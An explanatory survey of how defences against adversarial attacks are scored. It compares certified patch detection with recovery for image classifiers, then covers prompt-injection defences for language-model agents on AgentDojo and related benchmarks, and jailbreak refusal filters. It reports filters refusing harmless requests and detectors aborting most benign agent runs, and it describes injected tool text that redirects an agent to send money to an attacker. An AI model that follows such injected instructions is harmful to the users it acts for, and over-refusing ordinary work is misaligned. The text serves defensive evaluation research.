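Detection is easier to prove than recovery, because a system that always returns the right label also satisfies "the right label or an alert". The simplest masking detector raises an alert if any one-mask copy gets a different label from the full image. To certify an image for this detector, an evaluator checks only the 36 one-mask copies, out of the 666 masked copies that PatchCleanser's certificate requires. With the same classifier and masks, the detector certifies every image that PatchCleanser certifies, plus those classified correctly under every single mask but not under every pair. When Xiang and colleagues ran Minority Reports on ImageNet with PatchCleanser's masks, it certified up to 74.3% of images, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

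A better classifier can outweigh this advantage. On CIFAR-10, with patches of the same relative size, PatchCleanser has a certified recovery accuracy of 89.1%, while Minority Reports achieves 77.6% for the weaker guarantee. However, PatchCleanser used a large pretrained network, and Minority Reports used a small one with 600,000 parameters.

Researchers disagree about whether detection, the easier guarantee, is good enough, just as they do about flags in general. Xiang and colleagues consider a fully autonomous car, which has no driver to take over after an alert. Huang, Ma and Li (2021) prefer an alert in *PatchCensor*, because recovery may be impossible when the patch covers the object that the system has to recognise. When they shrank CIFAR-10 pictures inside their frames from 32 pixels wide to 20, an older recovery defence that votes over narrow strips of the image certified far fewer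 of them. Small objects also cause false alerts in masking detectors, because a mask that hides the object is likely to change the label even when nobody has attacked the image.

### Clean accuracy with and without the alerts

Papers on certified detection differ on whether a benign image that sets off an alert counts towards clean accuracy. McCoyd and colleagues exclude it. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) seems to do the same, since its clean accuracy on ImageNet falls from 62.9% to 60.9% when a threshold that affects only the alerts is lowered.

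Huang and colleagues' clean accuracy includes benign images that the model labels correctly but that set off an alert. They note in a footnote that this definition differs from earlier work. PatchCensor has a clean accuracy of 81.8% on ImageNet, which they present as equal to the undefended model's, and a certified accuracy of 67.1% for a 2% patch. But PatchCensor raises an alert whenever its masked predictions disagree, so the images it labels correctly without an alert are exactly the ones it certifies. Its clean accuracy is therefore also 67.1% by McCoyd and colleagues' definition, which excludes images that set off an alert. About 18% of the benign images that the model labels correctly set off an alert (14.7 of 81.8 points).

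Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, also ignore alerts in their clean accuracy, but they report a false-alert ratio, which is the same as BFP. They compare three detectors that use 36 masks each:

- The simple detector raises an alert at any disagreement.
- The PatchGuard++ rule ignores a disagreeing copy if the classifier's confidence in its label is below a threshold. It certifies an image only if every masked copy gets the right label with confidence above the threshold.
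- HiCert, their own detector, raises an alert at any disagreement and also when a masked copy agrees with the full image but has low confidence. It certifies an image if every masked copy with a wrong label has confidence below the threshold.

HiCert's proof again relies on the mask that hides the patch. If the model labels the masked copy correctly, that label differs from the attacker's wrong one, and the system raises an alert. If the model labels the copy incorrectly, its confidence is low, so the system raises an alert even if the labels match.

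The table shows results on ImageNet for a 2% patch. The third and fifth columns come from Zhou and colleagues' breakdown of their results by outcome. PatchCleanser used a slightly better classifier than the detectors did.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, published | Right and no alert | Certified accuracy, published | Certified, and no alert when clean | False-alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser (recovery) | 83.9% | 83.9% | 62.1% | 62.1% | 0% |
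| Simple detector | 82.5% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| PatchGuard++ rule, threshold 0.5 | 82.5% | 77.9% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 5.6% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 82.5% | 61.4% | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.5% | 42.4% | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.5% | 13.7% | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% |

At a threshold of 0.9, HiCert answers correctly without an alert on fewer than one benign image in seven. It looks nearly perfect from the two published columns alone, because its certified accuracy is only 0.1 of a point below its clean accuracy. At a threshold of 1, as Zhou and colleagues note, it certifies and raises an alert on every image. Its certified accuracy would then be 82.5%, but its robust risk with detection, which counts a rejected clean image as a failure, would be 100%.

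McCoyd and colleagues certify an image only if the system also answers correctly on the clean version. By that standard, HiCert scores exactly the same as the PatchGuard++ rule at the same threshold, and the simple detector scores higher than both.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately omit this condition. They argue that an image that triggers an alert when clean isn't necessarily safe, because a patch might suppress the alert. Suppose the system misreads a cliff warning as a "no limit" sign but raises an alert. An attacker could use a patch to make the masked copies produce the same wrong label, which would suppress the alert. The simple detector can certify only one of the 8,751 ImageNet images that the classifier gets wrong. It also fails to certify some correctly classified images, which make up 13.2% of all images. HiCert at 0.8 cuts that share to 0.5%.

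HiCert also stops more of the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Out of 100 benign images, the simple detector lets through about seven wrong answers, while HiCert at 0.8 lets through about one. But HiCert also withholds 27 more right answers than the simple detector. This trade-off could suit the checkpoints Zhou and colleagues describe if staff can inspect everything the system flags, which would include 57% of ordinary cases.

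### Both guarantees, and comparisons between them

A few defences offer both guarantees. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) deals with models that label every pixel of a scene. It certifies 63% of pixels for detection against a 1% patch and 46% for recovery against a 0.5% patch, so the gap would probably be wider at equal patch sizes.

*CrossCert* (2024) detects attacks by comparing the labels from two recovery defences. According to Zhou and colleagues, it also guarantees that it will raise no alarm on some of its certified images, so the guarantee for those images is closer to recovery. Its certified detection accuracy on ImageNet is 64.8%, below the simple detector's 69.3%, and it is much slower because it runs both defences.

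People still compare recovery results with detection results, even when the guarantees are labelled. Xiang and Mittal put both kinds of defence in the same columns, explain the difference in the caption, and write that PatchGuard++ outperforms "all previous defenses" on high-resolution images. That claim compares its 39.0% certified detection on ImageNet with an earlier defence's 26.0% certified recovery. Huang and colleagues cite the same 26.0% as a reason to give up on recovery. PatchCleanser had by then reached 62.1% certified recovery, but they describe it as a detection defence.

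Xiang and colleagues compare the two kinds of certified accuracy at equal clean accuracy, although they call them "not directly comparable". At about 84% clean accuracy, PatchCleanser and Minority Reports both certify roughly 60% of images. The comparison is sound because every recovery certificate is also a detection certificate. A recovery defence that matches a detector on both clean and certified accuracy, with false alerts counted as losses, is therefore the better defence. In the table, PatchCleanser beats the PatchGuard++ rule by this standard, though part of its lead in clean accuracy comes from its better classifier.

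The simple detector certifies seven more images per hundred than PatchCleanser, but its guarantee is weaker and it gives 15 fewer right answers per hundred benign images. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) similarly criticises certified detection in general for using its fallback too often. An operator with a fallback that is easy to use might still choose the detector, but would need the false-alert rate to work out how often the fallback would be used.

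## Language-model agents: blocking an attack or finishing the task

Prompt injection resembles a patch attack, except that the attacker controls part of a text instead of one region of a picture. The usual target is a language-model agent, a program in which a language model carries out a user's request by calling tools such as an e-mail client, a web browser or a bank's payment system. The model reads the request and the tools' output as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell instructions from data. An attacker who can write part of that output, for instance by sending the user an e-mail or commenting on a web page, can therefore give the agent instructions. The attacker might pose as the user and ask the agent to send money to the attacker's account before doing anything else.

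Some defences scan tool outputs and stop the run when they find an injection, which is a form of flagging. Others delete the injected text and let the agent carry on with the rest, which is a form of repair, provided that the agent then finishes the user's task.

Unlike an image classifier, an agent can ignore the injection, do nothing harmful, and still fail the user's task. The filter may have deleted a line the agent needed, the attack may have distracted it, or the task may have been too hard for it anyway. Among the eight outcomes, such a run would fall in A4, "accepted, answer wrong", together with runs in which the attack succeeded. For agents, an evaluator therefore has to split A4 into "attack succeeded" and "safe but task failed".

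### What AgentDojo measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that later work on prompt injection still uses. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 attacked cases. After each run, a short program checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack it too.

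They report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Attack success is the share of attacked cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

Utility under attack is the counterpart of PSR, and like PSR it includes cases in which the attack would have failed anyway. By these definitions, no case can count towards both of the last two measures. The remainder is therefore the share of cases in which neither the user nor the attacker got what they wanted:

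$$\text{neither} = 1 - \text{utility under attack} - \text{attack success}.$$

For five undefended models, the remainder varies enormously:

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% | 36.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% | 56.9% |
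| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% | 73.9% |

An agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't by itself show that a model resists attacks. Command R+ has the lowest rate in the table, but it completes only a quarter of the user tasks, with or without an attack, and is probably no better at the attacker's tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tend to be easier to attack, and suggest that weak models often try to follow the injected instructions but fail to carry them out. Claude 3 Opus is an exception, since it is nearly as capable as GPT-4o but attacks on it succeed a quarter as often.

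The same problem arises with defences. Debenedetti and colleagues added several to GPT-4o. One, a detector from ProtectAI, reads each tool result and aborts the run if it finds an injection. Another, the tool filter, has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, so an agent asked to summarise e-mails has no tool for sending them. A third repeats the user's request after every tool result.

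| Defence for GPT-4o | Utility under attack | Attack success | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 47.7% | 2% |
| Detector that stops the run | 21.1% | 8% | 71% |
| Tool filter | 56.3% | 7.5% | 36% |
| Repeated request | 67.3% | 27.8% | 5% |

(Debenedetti and colleagues also print an attack success of 57.7% for the undefended agent. Either that figure is wrong or some runs count twice, because adding it to utility under attack gives more than 100%.)

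Under MagNet's rule, which treats a flagged attack as a full success, the detector would score 92% and the repeated request 72%. The order reverses for utility under attack, where the detector scores 21% and the repeated request 67%. The detector and the tool filter let through almost the same share of attacks, but the agent finishes more than twice as many tasks with the tool filter.

However, utility under attack underrates a detector that stops the run. A perfect detector would abort every run in which the agent reads an injection, so it would score close to zero. Correct detections account for part of the fall from 50% to 21%, so evidence of false alarms has to come from benign utility. Debenedetti and colleagues write that this detector has "too many false positives" and significantly degrades utility.

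### When the detector stops nearly everything

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) later tested a newer blocking detector with two models on AgentDojo. Attack success was 0.00% for both. When there was no attack, GPT-4o completed 67 of the 97 tasks without the detector and seven with it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 86 without it and eight with it. The large difference in the models' ability hardly matters if false alarms stop almost every run. The closest equivalent to a BFP here is the share of tasks completed without the detector that the agent fails to complete with it. For GPT-4o, this is at least 60 out of 67, or 90%.

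*AutoDojo* (2026) tests three detectors on a newer set of tasks. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on the GitHub tasks, under fixed attacks:

| Detector | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 41.1% |
| PromptGuard | 55% | 44.4% |
| PIGuard | 30% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI | 5% | 8.9% |

PromptGuard leaves most benign tasks unaffected but gives no protection. ProtectAI's detector cuts attack success by nearly four-fifths, but it also prevents almost all of the agent's useful work. A paper that reported only the last column could present this detector as a strong defence.

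Part of the trouble is that an agent reads many tool results in a single run, and one false alarm is enough to end it. If a detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean tool results, and a task involves $n$ of them, then the chance of losing the run is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n,$$

assuming that the false alarms are independent. A false-positive rate of 1% per result becomes 10% over ten results. The more elaborate AgentDojo tasks need up to 18 tool calls, so a rate that would be tolerable for single images can ruin a long task. An evaluator should therefore say whether a false-positive rate is per tool result or per task.

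As with the patch detectors, an attacker can also stop the agent at will by planting something that sets off the alarm.

### PromptArmor: finding the injection and cutting it out

Das and colleagues argue that a defence should remove the suspicious text and let the agent continue. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, do this with an off-the-shelf language model as the guard. It works in three steps:

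1. The guard model reads a tool result and says whether it contains an injection.
2. If it does, the guard quotes the injected text.
3. A simple program deletes that text from the tool result and passes the rest to the agent.

The guard's quotation may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the program searches for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them. If an attacker puts half of an injection before a legitimate paragraph and half after it, and the guard quotes the two halves together, the program could therefore delete the paragraph too.

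Shi and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the share of clean tool results that the guard flags, and the false-negative rate as the share of contaminated ones that it misses. They tested several guards with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Defence | False positives | False negatives | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-3.5, basic prompt | 0.06% | 60.2% | 70.1% | 34.5% |
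| PromptArmor, GPT-3.5, fuller prompt | 11.2% | 15.7% | 51.4% | 6.8% |
| PromptArmor, GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptArmor, o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.4% | 0.1% |
| Repeated request | – | – | 76.4% | 29.9% |
| Tool filter | – | – | 18.8% | 0.8% |

The last two columns are calculated differently. Shi and colleagues ran four attacks on each case and averaged utility over the four, but counted an attack success if any of the four achieved its goal. The first row therefore adds up to 119%, and subtracting from 100% gives no meaningful result.

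The two rows for GPT-3.5 show a trade-off like that of moving a threshold. Shi and colleagues added a definition of "prompt injection" to GPT-3.5's prompt because the model lacked knowledge of the term. With the definition, it missed far fewer injections but flagged 11% of clean tool results, and the agent finished fewer tasks than it had with no defence. Attack success fell by 28 percentage points and utility under attack by 19.

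With GPT-4.1 as the guard, no attack succeeded, so the remainder is reliable in this one row. The agent failed the user's task in 28% of cases. Shi and colleagues don't report benign utility, so it's unclear how many of those tasks GPT-4.1 would have failed with no attack and no filter.

Utility under attack can also be misleading. Repeating the user's request achieves utility as high as the best version of PromptArmor, but it still lets attackers achieve their goals in 30% of cases. The tool filter blocks nearly every attack, but four out of five tasks fail.

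### DataFilter: rewriting what the agent reads

In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to remove injected instructions instead of prompting an existing model to do it. DataFilter, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reads the user's request and the outside data, then outputs the data without the injection.

Wang and colleagues built the filter's training examples from 19,000 ordinary pairs of a request and some data. They kept one copy of each pair unchanged, to teach the filter to leave clean data alone. They made three more copies with a simulated attack inserted at the start, middle or end, and trained the filter to return only the original data. Early versions sometimes deleted the injection but then corrupted the remaining text by inventing an ending for it. To discourage this, they cut some of the data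 short and trained the filter to reproduce the abrupt ending.

The filter needs the user's request because harmless data can also contain instructions. One AgentDojo e-mail, for example, lists things to do during the week, and an agent may well need to read it. When Wang and colleagues trained a filter without the request, attack success on AgentDojo was 0%, but the filter achieved this by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones.

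DataFilter raises no alarms, so Wang and colleagues judge it by its effect on the agent's work. The table gives their results for GPT-4o under AgentDojo's "important instructions" attack, which is disguised as an urgent message to be dealt with first. The last column again assumes that no case counts twice.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
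| None | 81.4% | 46.7% | 42.2% | 11.1% |
| PromptGuard | 71.1% | 35.7% | 25.9% | 38.4% |
| Tool filter | 68.0% | 62.1% | 6.9% | 31.0% |
| PromptArmor | 72.2% | 67.1% | 2.5% | 30.4% |
| DataFilter | 79.4% | 72.5% | 0.2% | 27.3% |

Of the four defences, DataFilter has the best result in every column, though the undefended agent completes slightly more benign tasks and leaves fewer cases with neither goal achieved. DataFilter lowers attack success by 42 points but raises utility under attack by only 26. In the other 16 points of runs, the agent no longer carries out the attack but doesn't finish the user's task either. That is still much better for the user than an agent that sends money to a stranger, but an attack success rate close to zero doesn't mean that the attacks have no effect.

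The filter does not cause all of those failures. Even with no attack, the agent with DataFilter fails about a fifth of its tasks. AgentDojo also contains cases that no filter could fix. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one in which the agent has to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the payment details in the file, so deleting the injection leaves the agent without the details it needs.

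Out of 97 benign tasks, the agent completes two fewer with DataFilter and nine fewer with PromptArmor. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4o's results vary between runs even at its most deterministic setting, so a difference of two tasks could be chance. They had to rebuild PromptArmor from its description and changed its prompt, so the drop of nine may not fairly measure the original. They say their version sometimes deleted benign content.

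Reported results conflict for DataSentinel, which detects injections by checking whether the data can distract a model from a known task. Shi and colleagues report that it flags only 0.10% of clean tool results on AgentDojo. At that rate, a task with 18 tool calls would face a false alarm less than 2% of the time. But in tests by Wang and colleagues, DataSentinel cuts benign utility from 81.4% to 36.6%, which they attribute to its high false-positive rate. Both results can't be true of the same setup. The 36.6% figure is also odd because, with DataSentinel, the agent completed far more tasks under the simplest attack (63.0%) than under no attack.

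Wang and colleagues report that DataFilter reduces utility by about 1% on average, but this figure depends heavily on the choice of benign data. It averages a two-point loss on AgentDojo with a 0.1-point gain on AlpacaEval2, a set of 805 general requests. Only 208 of those requests come with any data, so DataFilter has nothing to filter in the other three-quarters. Even DataSentinel, which loses 45 points on AgentDojo, loses only 0.4 on AlpacaEval2.

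All these figures come from fixed attacks. Attacks that adapt to the defence succeed far more often against every defence that Wang and colleagues tested with them, including their own.

### Legitimate text deleted along with the injection

PromptArmor's false-positive rate covers only clean tool results. A filter that correctly detects an attack can also delete legitimate text from the contaminated result. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss word by word.

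PromptLocate runs after a detector has found an attack. It splits the text into short segments, placing a boundary where neighbouring words differ in meaning. It then uses a binary search to find the shortest run of opening segments that the detector flags, and marks the last segment in that run as part of the injection. The attacker may also have planted material for the injected instruction to work on, which the detector misses because it contains no instruction. To find this material, PromptLocate checks whether the segments after a marked one make the rest of the text less predictable to a small language model, as material from an unrelated task should.

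Two rates describe the deletion:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{injected words deleted}}{\text{all words deleted}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{injected words deleted}}{\text{all injected words}}.$$

A filter with low precision deletes legitimate text, and one with low recall leaves parts of the attack behind. Jia and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4o completed the user's task with clean data, contaminated data, and data that PromptLocate had cleaned.

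| Setting | Precision | Recall | Task done, clean data | Task done, attacked | Task done, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 98% | 96% | 81% | 80% | 81% |
| Travel | 86% | 94% | 65% | 37% | 63% |
| Slack | 97% | 73% | 90% | 62% | 71% |
| Workspace | 86% | 90% | 68% | 30% | 63% |

In the travel and workspace tasks, about one in seven of the words PromptLocate deleted was legitimate, but the agent recovered most of its performance. It recovered less in the Slack tasks, where PromptLocate deleted little legitimate text but left about a quarter of the injected words in place. The attack succeeded only 5% of the time there, but the agent still failed many tasks that it could do with clean data.

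Precision doesn't show how much legitimate text survives. Suppose a filter deletes 100 words from an e-mail, 14 of them legitimate. If the e-mail had 900 legitimate words, the filter has deleted under 2% of them, but if it had 40, the filter has deleted 35%. Some words also matter more than others. An agent can pay a bill without the greeting but not without the account number. The share of legitimate words deleted and the change in task completion would both be worth reporting beside precision.

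Sometimes the natural unit for scoring is larger than a word, such as a whole review. Jia and colleagues took 30 products, each with seven genuine reviews and an injection spread over three fake ones. A standard detector, applied to each review separately, flagged 60% of the genuine reviews and missed 69% of the fake ones. PromptLocate's search flagged 1% and missed 2%. Because every set of reviews contained an attack, scoring whole sets would produce no false positives, even for a detector that discarded four of every seven genuine reviews.

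In the banking row, the agent completes 80% of the user tasks under attack, almost as many as with clean data. But Jia and colleagues report that the attack succeeds in 65% of the same cases before deletion. If both figures describe the same runs, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 45% of them. A user whose bill was paid might not notice the attack until the next bank statement. AgentDojo's definition of utility under attack excludes runs that complete both tasks, because they have a harmful side effect, but Jia and colleagues seem to count them as completed tasks.

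Benign utility and utility under attack also weight the settings differently. Jia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use a larger edition of AgentDojo with 949 attacked cases. Workspace tasks make up 41% of the benign tasks but 59% of the attacked cases. The results on clean data average 74% with the benign weights and 72% with the attacked weights. Utility under attack can therefore be about two points lower than benign utility even when the agent does exactly the same thing.

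Jia and colleagues note that an operator can either discard all contaminated data or delete the injected text and use the rest. Discarding everything avoids the remaining risk, but the agent then can't do the task. Using the cleaned data lets the agent finish more often, with a small chance that leftover fragments still mislead it. Jia and colleagues expect using the cleaned data to become the better choice as deletion methods improve.

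### Helpful instructions and careless deletion

It isn't always clear whether deleting an instruction is a mistake. Das and colleagues propose a filter that removes every instruction addressed to an AI system, malicious or not, and leaves those addressed to people. They base it on an old principle of computer security, that data should not contain executable instructions. By that principle, a web page should not tell visiting agents which form to use, and deleting the sentence that does so is correct.

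According to *StepGuard* (2026), the newer AgentDyn benchmark includes helpful instructions from third parties and longer tasks that force the agent to change its plans. Deleting a helpful instruction there can make the user's task impossible. A filter that deletes instructions too freely may still score well on AgentDojo, where fewer tasks depend on them. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports benign utility, utility under attack and attack success for each type of defence.

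Das and colleagues tested two versions of their filter, one with extra training on synthetic attacks. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are consistent with the edition of AgentDojo that has 949 attacked cases.

| Defence | Benign tasks done (of 97) | User's task done under attack (of 949) | Attacker's goal achieved (of 949) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 779 | 47 |
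| Filter | 82 | 778 | 11 |
| Filter, extra training | 82 | 750 | 7 |

The version with extra training ranks first on attack success because it stops four more attacks than the plainer version, but the agent also completes 28 fewer user tasks. The plainer version would be the better choice for most operators, unless a single successful attack would be extremely damaging.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already hard to hijack, which left little for the filter to improve. With GPT-4o, the version of the filter with extra training lowers attack success from 34.7% to 3.5% and raises utility under attack from 46.9% to 63.8%. The benefit of a filter depends on the agent it protects, so results from an older or weaker model may not apply to a new one.

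### Refusing harmful requests

Filters against harmful requests face a different attacker, the user. In a jailbreak, the user words a prompt to get a forbidden answer from the model, such as instructions for making a weapon. There is no legitimate task to finish, so a refusal is a complete success, and the objection to counting flags as successes mostly doesn't apply. The filter makes the model less useful only when it refuses harmless requests.

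*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that the AI company Anthropic built for its Claude models. Anthropic compared refusals with and without the filters on 5,000 random conversations from its Claude.ai service, covering both free and paying users. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. With so few extra refusals, chance alone could move the measured increase to anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.6 points.

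The increase isn't strictly a BFP, because a random sample of traffic may include some harmful requests, and refusing those is correct. Someone would have to read the additional refusals to count the mistakes. But the sample does show an operator how often ordinary customers will notice the filter.

Anthropic tested the successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) by measuring refusals on production traffic during the first week after deployment. Live traffic includes people's reactions to the filter, such as rewording a refused question, which a replay of old conversations can't capture. But each system gets a different week's traffic, so a small difference between two systems' refusal rates may come from the users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls the final system's refusal rates "acceptable".

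The same evaluation measures robustness by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that human testers found per thousand queries. Anthropic counted queries only from testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, presumably to leave out people who weren't really attacking. But a stricter classifier pushes more testers over the 5% threshold, which adds queries to the denominator and lowers the rate even if the testers find just as many vulnerabilities.

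Evaluators can also measure false refusals with curated sets of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer or a nurse's question about a fatal dose. A filter that reacts to alarming words will refuse many of them, and each refusal is clearly a mistake because somebody has checked every prompt. But such prompts are rare in ordinary use, so the refusal rate on a curated set is a poor estimate of how often a typical user will be refused.

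The two kinds of test can rank filters differently. Suppose that 1% of ordinary requests are harmless look-alikes, and that two filters have these invented refusal rates:

| | Look-alikes refused | Other harmless requests refused | All harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| Filter 2 | 5% | 0.3% | 0.35% |

Filter 2 does much better on the curated set, while Filter 1 does slightly better on random traffic. Filter 1 would annoy fewer people overall, but its mistakes would mainly affect people whose normal work sounds dangerous, such as a toxicologist, who would have about one question in five refused.

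## The cases compared, and what a fair report contains

More than a dozen headline figures have been reported for the defences described so far, and few of them can be compared directly. The table expresses each figure in terms of the eight outcomes, where A is the total of A1 to A4 and B is the total of B1 to B4. The last column gives the result for the invented system in the worked example, which has 700, 80, 120 and 100 inputs in A1 to A4, and 855, 45, 15 and 85 in B1 to B4.

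| Defence or test | Headline figure | What it counts | Out of | Benign cost included? | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | "Classification accuracy" under attack | A1 + A2 + A3 | A | No, separate score | 90% |
| 2019 ensemble | DSR | A1 + A3, by the definition | A | No, separate BFP | 82% |
| 2019 pure detectors | DSR | A2 + A3 | A | No, separate BFP | 20% |
| XEnsemble | Average DSR | A1 + A3, and flagged out-of-distribution pictures | Mean of eleven attacks and two other sets | No | – |
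| XEnsemble | "Benign accuracy" | B1 + B2 + B3 | B | No, flags count as successes | 91.5% |
| Feature squeezing | Detection rate | A3 | A3 + A4 | No, separate rate | 54.5% |
| Capsule network | Undetected rate | A4 | A | No, but threshold set for 5% false positives | 10% |
| RAPID | Repaired accuracy | A1 + B1 | Successful attacks, plus originals where the attack failed | Partly | – |
| Attractors | Overall attack success | A4 | A | No, but threshold set for 5% false positives | 10% |
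| Tramèr's test | Robust accuracy with detection | Originals in B1 with no altered copy in A4 | Original images | Yes | 75.5% to 85.5% |
| FLSS | "Robust accuracy" | A1 | A1 + A4 | No | 87.5% |
| Patch recovery | Certified accuracy | Images whose patched copies all fall in A1 | Test images | No, separate clean accuracy | At most 70% |
| Patch detection | Certified accuracy | Images with no patched copy in A4 | Test images | No, and some clean accuracies ignore alerts | At most 90% |
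| AgentDojo | Utility under attack | A1 | Attacked cases | No, separate benign utility | 70% |
| AgentDojo | Attack success | Part of A4 | Attacked cases | No, separate benign utility | At most 10% |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Added refusals | B2 + B3 | Sampled traffic | Measures only this | 6% |

Under attack, the invented system scores anywhere from 20% to 90% on the figures where higher is better. No single one of these figures is enough to work out the others. Three independent figures fix the shares of A1 to A4, and another three fix the shares of B1 to B4, so a reader needs six. Wei and colleagues publish three for their ImageNet ensemble (PSR, TSR and BFP), and Meng and Chen publish two for each attack on MagNet. To calculate a rejection loss that depends on the size of the change, a reader needs more than these six figures.

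### Flags, failed attacks and false positives

Much of the spread comes from the 200 attacked inputs that the invented system flags. MagNet's rule counts all of them as successes, DSR counts 120 and PSR counts none, while FLSS leaves them out of the calculation.

Including attacks that would have failed anyway can also hide how much a defence contributed. Yang and Li tested RAPID with two language models, BERT and DeBERTa, as the classifier. On AGNews under the BAE attack, repaired accuracy was 93.6% with BERT and 93.4% with DeBERTa. But the undefended models already scored 74.8% and 81.6%, so RAPID added about 19 points for BERT and 12 for DeBERTa.

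False positives are the hardest cases to trace because a wrongly flagged benign input can count as a failure, count as a success or make no difference, depending on the metric. If the system tries to repair the input, the false positive may be counted as an ordinary wrong answer instead.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them are adversarial. The table compares two of the 2019 ImageNet defences, the detector with a threshold of 0.5 and the three-copy ensemble, using their published rates. For simplicity, it applies BFP to all 9,900 benign inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong.

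| | Detector, threshold 0.5 | Three-copy ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 5,841 | 297 |
| Attacks flagged | 97 | 11 |
| Attacks repaired | 0 | 73 |
| Attacks that get through | 3 | up to 17 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| False alarms per attack stopped | 60 | 3.6 |

The detector catches nearly every attack, yet only about one alarm in 60 is real. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is adversarial, and the defence flags a share $d$ of the attacks and a share $b$ of the benign inputs, then the share of alarms that are real is

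$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\, b}.$$

When $\pi$ is small, $b$ matters far more than $d$, because it applies to almost all of the inputs.

Most of the ensemble's alarms are also false, partly because it repairs 73 of the 100 attacks without raising an alarm, which leaves at most 27 for it to flag. Repairing attacks does not reduce the 297 false alarms. A system that repaired every attack this way would have no real alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is a poor measure of a defence that repairs. The last row of the table is a fairer measure because it counts repaired attacks as stopped.

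The same problem is well known in computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false-alarm rate, a detector that caught 70% of intrusions would still have 58% of its alarms be real. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect detection.

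Axelsson concludes that evaluators should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to detect. By that standard, the detector in the table would need a BFP of about 1% for half its alarms to be real. If one input in 10,000 were adversarial, the BFP would have to be about 0.01%.

False alarms also make the real ones less useful. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but he cites research on people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. That research suggests that most operators have stopped trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

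### How much 100 images can show

Many of the attack results rest on 100 images. If a defence succeeds on 97 of them, its true success rate could easily be a few points higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates, using a method whose ranges contain the true rate about 95% of the time. One standard method, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

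where $p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of images and $z$ is 1.96. For 97 successes out of 100, it runs from 91.5% to 99.0%.

Against one version of the C&W attack, Wei and Liu report a DSR of 94% for MagNet, 97% for XEnsemble and 100% for NIC. The interval is 87.5% to 97.2% for MagNet and 96.3% to 100% for NIC, so NIC's score is consistent with a failure on about one image in 27.

Two defences may differ in quality even if their intervals overlap. If both faced the same images, an evaluator can compare them using only the images where one succeeded and the other failed. If there are three such images, two equally good defences would still produce a result where all three favour the same defence one time in four. If there are six, all six would favour the same defence only about one time in 32, so that result is better evidence of a real difference.

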